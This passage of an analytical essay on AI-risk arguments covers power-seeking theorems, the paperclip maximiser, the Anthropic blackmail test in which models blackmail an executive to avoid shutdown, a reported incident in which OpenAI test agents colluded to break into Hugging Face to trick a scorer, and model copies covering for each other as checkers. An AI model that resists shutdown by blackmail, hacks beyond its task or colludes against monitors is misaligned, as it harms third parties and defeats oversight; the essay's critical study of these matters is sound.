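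The significance of such a result depends on what the test can detect. Take any three outcomes and ask a model about each pair. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and two of them are circular, so a model that answers at random will produce circles 25% of the time. Now suppose a model has a firm ranking but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e. A circle then appears with probability:

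e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If e is 10%, the model produces circles 9% of the time, and if e is 1%, about 1% of the time. A model with a settled ranking could therefore produce a few circles by mistake.

The absence of circular preferences doesn't prove that a model ranks outcomes. Suppose a researcher always lists outcomes in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first one. Its answers are transitive, but they reflect only the order of the list. Asking each question in both orders exposes this, because the model's pick changes when the order is reversed.

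Completeness is harder to test, because a question that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer can't reveal that the model has no preference. Thornley's egg example suggests a better test. If a model picks the egg and the album equally often, researchers can add a dollar to the egg and ask again. A clear shift towards the egg suggests indifference, whereas no shift suggests a preferential gap.

Even a model that passes all these tests may be coherent only in its answers. A survey about imaginary outcomes doesn't show whether an agent with access to a bank account will spend money to bring about the outcomes it favoured in the survey.

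### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, treats the last step of the argument mathematically. It studies agents in Markov decision processes, which are models where an agent moves between states of the world and a reward function gives each state a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the agent by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

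Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path goes through a corridor to a single final state, A. The right path goes through a hall with doors to three final states, B, C and D. Wherever the agent ends up, it stays forever and collects that state's reward at every step.

If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. In 18 of these, the highest reward is behind one of the hall's doors (B, C or D), so going right is best for three-quarters of the reward functions. If A stands for being switched off, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, uses "tend to" in this sense, so optimal agents tend to do something if it is optimal for most reward functions. The proof relies on symmetry. For any reward function that favours A, swapping A's reward with B's, C's or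 D's gives a reward function that favours the hall.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. It averages the difference over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the corridor's power is 0.5, the average value of one such number, and the hall's is 0.75, the average value of the highest of three.

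The result is clearest for agents that care about their long-run average reward. An impatient agent may give up options to get something sooner. Suppose A gives a reward of 3 per step and the best state beyond the hall gives 4, but takes one step longer to reach. With a discount factor of γ, the agent then goes right only if 4γ is greater than 3, which means γ must be above 0.75.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result from optimal agents to any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, including a perverse one that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. The lowest of the four rewards is also behind one of the hall's doors in 18 of the 24 cases, so the perverse agent usually goes right too. The result therefore survives the objection that no real AI is optimal, but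 the extension also shows that it comes from counting outcomes and has little to do with intelligence.

### From most goals to likely goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind show that AI is likely to disempower people. He explains that power in Turner's model is roughly the ability to reach valuable states later. A student who chooses a broad degree over a narrow one gains this kind of power without taking any from anyone. Someone who argues from these theorems that AI is likely to take over would also have to show that the options an AI gains are options that people lose, and that the AI would do better by taking them than by cooperating.

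In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that offer more options later. But he finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he thinks these results only weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

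Such a bias can be slight. Suppose an agent must choose between A, B, and a coin toss between C and D, and its utility for each of the four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss has the highest expected utility about 29% of the time, and A and B about 35% each. Without any bias, each option would be at 33%. Knowing that the agent is rational therefore tells you very little about which option it will choose.

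Turner and Gallow both count possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows applies here too. Suppose a fork leads to 100 final states, one of which is being switched off. Counting reward functions suggests that 99% of agents would avoid that state. But if training gives a system a 95% chance of preferring to be switched off when asked, the chance that it will avoid being switched off is only about 5%. A defender can reply that 5% would still be alarming in a system able to act on its preference, and that nobody knows how to train a system to 95%, let alone verify it. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem adds little evidence for it, and the evidence has to come from studying training.

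Turner's thesis makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

### When power is worth the risk

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he models choices as decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Smaller amounts of power are often hard to compare. For example, a laboratory is more useful than a television station for some goals and less useful for others. You can't predict which of the two an AI would want without knowing its goal, but an agent with absolute power could have both.

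The chance of success also matters. Suppose an agent that cooperates with people gets a share c of what it wants. If it tries to seize control, it gets everything with probability q; otherwise people shut it down and it gets nothing. Seizing control has the higher expected utility only if q is greater than c, so an agent that would get 90% of what it wants by cooperating should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If c is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agents, the proportion that should try equals q, so raising the chance of success from 10% to 99% raises that proportion from 10% to 99%. This fits Tarsney's conclusion, and it means good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave.

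The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to cause human extinction. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may also care at least modestly about the people living in them. If the agent in the example above would lose something it valued by harming people, it would need a higher chance of success before trying.

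Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to specify which alternative the act is compared with. Acquiring a spare factory makes an AI more likely to meet its production target than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than repairing the factory it already has. So an agent won't necessarily choose to acquire resources just because doing so is better than doing nothing.

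Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but this offers limited reassurance. A planning system that scores every possible future by its current goal would still give a low score to futures in which it had abandoned that goal, so it would tend to avoid them whether or not rationality required it to.

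### Approximate coherence

The critics have shown that capable AI need not be an ideal maximiser, but an agent can be dangerous without being one. Suppose that an agent at Turner's first fork takes the best path 90% of the time and otherwise picks left or right at random. If its goal is also random, it goes right with a probability of:

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%

The figure for a perfect maximiser is 75%. Making the agent less consistent therefore barely changes where it goes, though changing its goal could make far more difference.

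The board of three directors is a similar case. Its preferences are circular, so a trader could in principle pump it for money, but the company may still grow rich, buy out its rivals and lobby against regulation. None of this requires a complete ranking of every possible future. An AI with inconsistent preferences about most things could likewise resist shutdown if it had the means and finishing its current task mattered enough to it.

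## Invented cases, constructed tests and real incidents

People were using invented cases to argue about powerful AI agents long before anyone could test one. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003. In the usual telling, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make paperclips. Harming people is not part of that goal, but they might switch the machine off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. So it kills them and turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People cite this story to support several claims, some much stronger than others.

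### What the paperclip maximiser can show

An invented case can show that something is possible, at least in the sense that it involves no contradiction. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that can write poetry or build a paperclip factory, and that ranks the two plans by how many paperclips it expects each to produce. The agent will choose the factory, however well someone argues for the poetry, so a very capable system could have a goal that people find stupid. MIRI compares the agent to a corporation that maximises its net present value, a simple goal that still leads to a lot of complicated planning.

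One invented case can also refute a claim that something must be so. The paperclip maximiser shows that an AI could kill us without hating us, contrary to what many people assume. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI often cite it to make this point, which is probably its best use. But the story can't refute a claim about what engineers will actually build, because someone can describe even an impossible machine, such as a perpetual motion machine, in great detail.

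The story is least useful for estimating a probability. Suppose it requires four things: developers give the machine an open-ended goal, training makes it pursue that goal and nothing else, it becomes powerful enough to overcome resistance, and nobody notices the problem in time. If each has a probability of 90% once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 66%. If each has a probability of 50%, the total is about 6%. The storyteller assumes that all four happen, so the story gives no reason to prefer either estimate. A critic who shows that the story is very unlikely hasn't shown that AI is safe, because AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way.

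The machine in the story also resembles an older kind of AI. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown cites a blogger who has worked on AI and who describes the paperclip maximiser as a reinforcement learning program, meaning one trained by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. Its makers specified the reward badly, since it counts paperclips and leaves out everything else they care about. The blogger thinks reinforcement learning works well only in small, constrained worlds such as video games, and that people formed their ideas about AI before language models changed the field. But developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so a badly specified reward is still a problem.

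### Garfinkel on toy examples

Garfinkel complains that the classic arguments rely on toy examples and fuzzy concepts, and this complaint applies well to the paperclip maximiser. Lempel and colleagues, who interviewed him, list "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals" among the fuzzy concepts.

He answers with toy examples of his own. In one, he makes the same point about preferences that he made about designs with the open aeroplane windows. Most preferences a person could have about how to arrange the matter in a room involve tearing up every object, because there are far more ways to scatter the pieces than to keep the objects whole, yet hardly anyone wants to do this.

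Garfinkel was somewhat optimistic about what training would produce. He reasoned that developers can train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either, so perhaps they can also train systems to understand what people want.

Later developments have supported him on this point. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, whereas nobody knew how to teach those values to the game-playing systems of the 2010s. Some researchers have become much less worried, although a system can still understand what people want and do something else. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress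 on alignment.

Garfinkel also predicted that if AI develops gradually, people will probably see small versions of a safety problem before they see extreme ones.

### Cegłowski's cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, criticized the arguments for worrying about superintelligence in a 2016 talk. MIRI's reply paraphrases 22 of his arguments, several of which also rely on specific cases. Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat, but that didn't make him good at controlling one. In the 1930s the Australian military tried to massacre emus, and the emus outmanoeuvred it. Cegłowski's roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, but spent his days lying around playing World of Warcraft.

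The limits on what the paperclip maximiser can show also apply to these examples. The emu example refutes the claim that the more intelligent side always wins, and the roommate example refutes the claim that every intelligent agent is ambitious. Neither is evidence of how a conflict between people and a superhuman AI would usually end.

MIRI answers that people are easier to influence than cats. Even without a body, an AI with an internet connection could hire, persuade or blackmail someone. MIRI also argues that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later used traps, poison and birth control. There are still plenty of rats, but MIRI thinks we could probably wipe them out if we didn't mind the side effects. This is a reasonable argument that greater intelligence tends to win in the long run, but it is weaker for a single encounter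 or for an AI that is only slightly more capable than people.

The two sides address the paperclip maximiser most directly when they discuss motivation. Cegłowski expects complex minds to have complex motives. MIRI's example of the poetry and the factory shows only that a complex mind could have a simple goal, which doesn't rebut his claim about what is likely. MIRI's better reply is that complex goals need not be humane, so a machine with a hundred strange goals might be as dangerous as a machine with one.

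MIRI partly agrees with Cegłowski about the lazy roommate. People aren't maximisers, which suggests that engineers could design AI for limited tasks. But MIRI doubts that companies will do this unprompted, because they profit from systems that can solve more problems, and extra safety may cost them money. It adds that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". That is true of a mathematical formula, but less obviously true of a language model. Anyone can tell a language model in plain English to make ten paperclips and then stop, though experiments are needed to show whether it would.

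Cegłowski and MIRI also agree that we are unlikely to program ethics into a superintelligence correctly at the first attempt. Cegłowski points out that we can't even build a secure webcam. MIRI says this is a good reason not to try, and favours systems that can tolerate their designers' mistakes. His objection is therefore an argument against a plan for perfect AI, but it doesn't reduce the danger from imperfect AI.

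### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". His reason, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, is that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

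Pinker's criticism doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because the machine in the story doesn't want to dominate anyone. It takes over only because that helps it make paperclips. Pinker would have a stronger objection if he pointed out that the machine's single goal and lack of restraints are only stipulated.

Pinker's best argument, in a passage that Alexander quotes, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A machine can't work out how an untested virus will behave by reasoning alone. This is a strong objection to stories in which superintelligence removes every practical obstacle.

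Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will be more intelligent still. Critics had emphasized that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others, but GPT-4 could. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. If abilities rise together, it makes sense to call one model smarter than another. According to the Chinese report, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

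Alexander's most effective reply uses a spoof paper that Garfinkel and others wrote in 2017. It argues that machines can never be larger than people because size isn't a single quantity. A snake, for example, may be many feet long and only a few inches tall. But a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. This invented example is enough to refute the general principle that we can't rank things on a quality with several dimensions. It doesn't affect Pinker's point about experiments, because a smarter machine may still have to wait for their results, and it doesn't show what a smarter machine would try to do.

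Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every way that AI might kill everyone, so Alexander could be right about the risk even though such a detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. But the story's details don't support the estimate.

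In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also observes that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and inadequately constrained AI agents. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control. These recommendations do not depend on the hypothetical paperclip maximizer.

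### Dilemmas built to test AI models

Researchers can replace the imaginary machine with a real AI model. They still write the situation, but the model decides what to do in it. Transformer describes this work as research on "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study for convenience. Researchers build a toy environment to find out whether they can get a model to misbehave, how hard that is, and which remedies work.

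The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. In its main scenario, an AI model manages email for a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and is having an affair. The model has no instruction to blackmail him. Five models, all now old, did so in most runs: Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

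Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the model only two options, to blackmail the executive or accept the shutdown. The scenario therefore has the same structure as the ticking bomb case, where torture is the only way to save lives. In similar tests with more options, Claude Opus 4 tended to plead with decision-makers by email, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model. The scenario can refute the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone, but the 96% rate applies only to a situation designed to leave the model no harmless way to prevent the shutdown.

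Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research of this kind more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking exchanges with their animals, but when one team reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, it found that he was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of whether AI systems scheme against their developers have similar faults, in that they often rely on anecdotes and contrived scenarios, lack proper control conditions, and describe models in terms that suit human minds.

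The complaint that a scenario is contrived can mean that it would rarely come up. The rate at which a model harms people in ordinary use is:

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(harm, if it arises)

Anthropic's test measures only the last term. The table shows how much the other term matters for a hypothetical model that handles a billion tasks a day, using blackmail rates of 96% and 6.5%. The lower rate comes from a version of the test in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested and 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real.

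| How often the situation arises | Blackmail at a rate of 96% | Blackmail at a rate of 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million tasks | 96 a day | 6 or 7 a day |
| Once in a billion | About 1 a day | 1 every 15 days |
| Once in a trillion | 1 every 3 years | 1 every 42 years |

A rare situation can still do harm if a model is used widely enough, so a test result can matter even if its scenario is far-fetched. But nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, and we can't find out from the test.

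The complaint can also mean that the model treated the scenario as fiction. If so, the last term in the formula is wrong as well, because the model might behave differently with a real executive. The gap between 6.5% and 55.1% is weak evidence that it would behave worse, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour. Researchers would learn more by rerunning the same emails without the threat of shutdown, or with a harmless way to object to it, and seeing which changes alter what the model does.

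Another objection is that testers often remove the safeguards that would protect people in practice. In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) imagines engineers who strip a car of its seatbelts, airbags and automatic braking, crash it, and conclude from the state of the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the alarming AI incidents resemble this. The comparison is a fair warning against applying a rate from a stripped-down test to a finished product. But a test without seatbelts also shows how much depends on them, which is worth knowing if they sometimes fail. The comparison also doesn't fit AI incidents whose effects reach beyond the test, since a crash-tested car stays in the laboratory.

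### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best evidence so far about what such agents do in unscripted situations.

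OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. The agents recognised that their actions were unethical and outside the bounds of their task.

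This incident is much harder to dismiss than the blackmail test. Nobody wrote the situation as a moral dilemma, and the agents had a harmless option, which was to stop and fail. A crash test keeps the damage inside the laboratory, but these agents targeted a real company that had no part in the test. Hanania could still say that a finished product would have had more safeguards, but isolation was a safeguard too, and it failed.

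The break-in also supports one part of the paperclip story. The agents pursued a score in a way the people who set the task didn't want, and there is no sign that they bore Hugging Face any ill will. They sought access to its systems because that would help them pass, which is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts. Gowers used to argue that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, but now says that his objections at that time were the kind with well-known answers. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether or not the agents wanted anything, which people can dispute.

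In other respects the agents behaved very differently from the paperclip maximiser. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out something that would help the others, and one reason they gave for joining the attack was a general inclination to help their peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. (As Shah's twitching robot shows, any behaviour can be described as maximising something, in this case a collective score.) The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary with the same title, adds that they were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

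The version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and did not take part.

### How far the incident generalises

During the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board they shared, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That sounds like a precise measurement of how often AI agents will do such a thing. But the agents were reading one another's messages, and most of the activity came from a single unreleased model, so their decisions were far from independent. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a group like this is worth with the formula:

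n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents, and ρ measures how correlated their decisions were, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ was 0.5, the 533 agents provide about as much evidence as two independent agents would. If it was 0.1, they provide about as much as ten. Even a perfect estimate would apply to agents given hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and not to the same model helping someone with a tax return.

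The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied a single week, and had to let the company remove non-public information, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an independent inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would be better evidence about future danger than the number of agents is.

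The incident therefore shows that AI agents can act together, without permission, against a target outside their test. It doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use, or how likely extinction is. Killing everyone would take far more ability than breaking into a company to pass a test, and an agent would have to be willing to do something far worse. AI agents are becoming more capable, but nobody has measured how willing they would be to kill everyone.

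Commentators have drawn much stronger conclusions in both directions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning shot, and possibly the last. When Mounk asks about the same events in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, replies that extinction from AI is "a made-up risk", about as worrying as an alien landing. The investigator's description is reasonable as a warning about agents that companies can't contain, but the break-in is no evidence that the next failure will be the final one. Kaplan can fairly say that a break-in isn't an extinction, but he can't treat loss of control over AI agents as science fiction, because a mild form of it has now happened.

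Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Both incidents fit his first claim, since a break-in is a familiar harm, and Medicare's patients need protection from it whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. Neither incident can establish his second claim, which is about why companies neglect security. Cegłowski similarly worried that fear of distant dangers would distract people from near-term misuse of AI. MIRI, by contrast, expected attention to one danger to draw attention to the others.

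Garfinkel's prediction has held up. Failures that fall far short of catastrophe have come first, and developers can study and correct them. In the paperclip story, the first failure is catastrophic and leaves no chance for correction. But people can only learn from a small failure if they notice it. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't know that anything had happened until Hugging Face told it.

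## Newcomb's problem and AI systems that can be predicted

The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated by posting messages to each other. Other arguments about AI concern agents that can't communicate but can predict one another's actions, for instance because they are copies of the same program. These arguments go back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

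### Two boxes

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is usually right examined you. If she expected you to take only the opaque box, she put the million in it, and if she expected you to take both, she left it empty. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

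Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor expected this and put the million there. If p is the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever choice you make, then:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, where p is the probability that the predictor is right. So evidential decision theory recommends one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

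Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. Your choice can't cause money to appear in the box or vanish from it, so there are two cases to consider:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, so philosophers say that taking both dominates taking one. The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to this advantage, because if q is your probability that the opaque box is full, taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and taking one is worth q × $1,000,000.

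People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and that the reward doesn't make them rational. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not led to a consensus.

### Functional decision theory

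In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third answer. An agent following this theory treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure. If the procedure's output were "one box", her model would have given the same output and she would have filled the box, so the agent takes one box.

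Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It also holds between two prisoners who reason identically and must choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theorists defect because it pays $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does, so they get $1,000 each. Functional decision theorists cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

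Evidential decision theorists cooperate too, but evidential and functional decision theory recommend different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% risk. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If choosing to smoke would raise your probability of having the lesion by d, it would raise your probability of cancer by 0.98 × d. Under evidential decision theory, you should then not smoke if d is above about a tenth of a percentage point, although abstaining can't remove a lesion. Under functional decision theory, you should smoke, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of your decision.

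| | Newcomb's problem | Identical prisoners | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Evidential | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Functional | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that you can feel the craving before you choose, so you already have the evidence about the lesion and smoking adds nothing to it. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent who follows the version of the theory that uses this reply also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

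A causal decision theorist who learns about the boxes before the predictor examines her will want to commit to taking only the opaque box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. An AI that reasoned causally and could rewrite itself would have the same incentive, so it might make itself behave like a one-boxer, at least towards future predictors.

### Why AI researchers took up the problem

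Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who calls Newcomb's problem "a science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. It is less far-fetched for software, because a developer can copy a program, inspect its code and run it on the same input to see what it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues write that AI agents increasingly deal with one another and often run on the same language model. Models from different companies also tend to behave alike, partly because they learned from overlapping data. Some researchers use Newcomb's problem to test learning algorithms, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

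Neal thinks people could face Newcomb's problem too, because a predictor using ordinary statistics about people can do well enough for the theories to disagree. In such cases he would take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts, and if a simulation can be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the original. Causal decision theory then also recommends taking one box. Suppose you have probability s of being the simulation, and a simulation cares how much money the original gets. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is better when s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which is true when s is above about 0.1%.

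Running a copy of a language model doesn't always predict the model's choice, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. Suppose a model takes one box in 90% of runs and knows this. A developer runs a copy once and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. The box then has a 90% chance of being full whatever the model does, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Now suppose the model doesn't know whether its rate is 90% or 10% and considers them equally likely. If it takes one box, that is evidence for the higher rate, and the probability of a full box is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it takes both, the probability is 18%. A model's choice is therefore evidence about its copies only to the extent that the model doesn't know its own tendencies.

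### Which safety claims depend on it

Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work, and both copies have taken a forbidden shortcut. Each gets a small reward for reporting the other and a large penalty if the other reports it. If the copies care only about their own rewards, each should report the other under causal decision theory. Under evidential and functional decision theory, each should keep quiet, since it can expect the other to make the same choice. The claim that copies will cover for one another without communicating therefore depends partly on how they make decisions. The example also shows that cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. The company could use a different model as the checker, but this helps less if models from different companies think alike.

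Claims about trade between agents that never make contact depend on decision theory in a similar way, and so does the claim that an AI will ignore threats because it is predictably the sort of agent that ignores them.

Most safety work, such as testing models before release, does not depend on Newcomb's problem. A model that can't tell a test from real use has an ordinary causal reason to behave well. If it gains one unit by misbehaving in real use but loses ten by misbehaving in a test, it should behave well whenever it thinks the probability of a test is above one in eleven. The OpenAI agents had a message board, so functional decision theory isn't needed to explain how they worked together.

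### The bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives the best-known counterexample to the theory. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that the simulation took Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

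According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that you should take Left, because if your decision procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both imply that you should pay the $100. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should at least require you to take the best option when you know exactly what each one will give you.

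The two sides measure cost at different times. Let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars:

| What you do if you see the bomb | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction is made, the policy of taking Left has a lower expected cost than the policy of taking Right unless D, the dollar value placed on your life, is above $10²⁶, but following that policy once you see the bomb kills you.

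Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, defends the first column. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across everything that could have happened. Almost nobody with a policy of taking Left would ever see a bomb. Even a causal decision theorist would agree that this is a good reason to adopt the policy, if she could bind herself before the prediction. But it is a much weaker reason to take Left and burn to death when you can see that the prediction was wrong.

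Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, you can take Left when Left is safe and Right when it isn't. The simulation would then have taken Left, and the bomb is there only because the predictor made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. On this version, even a close relative of functional decision theory recommends paying the $100. The counterexample therefore works only if the simulation also saw the bomb.

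MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory recommends taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where you come from. She has no model of your decision procedure, so the theory apparently treats the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion problem and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the original appeal of taking one box had nothing to do with how the predictor worked.

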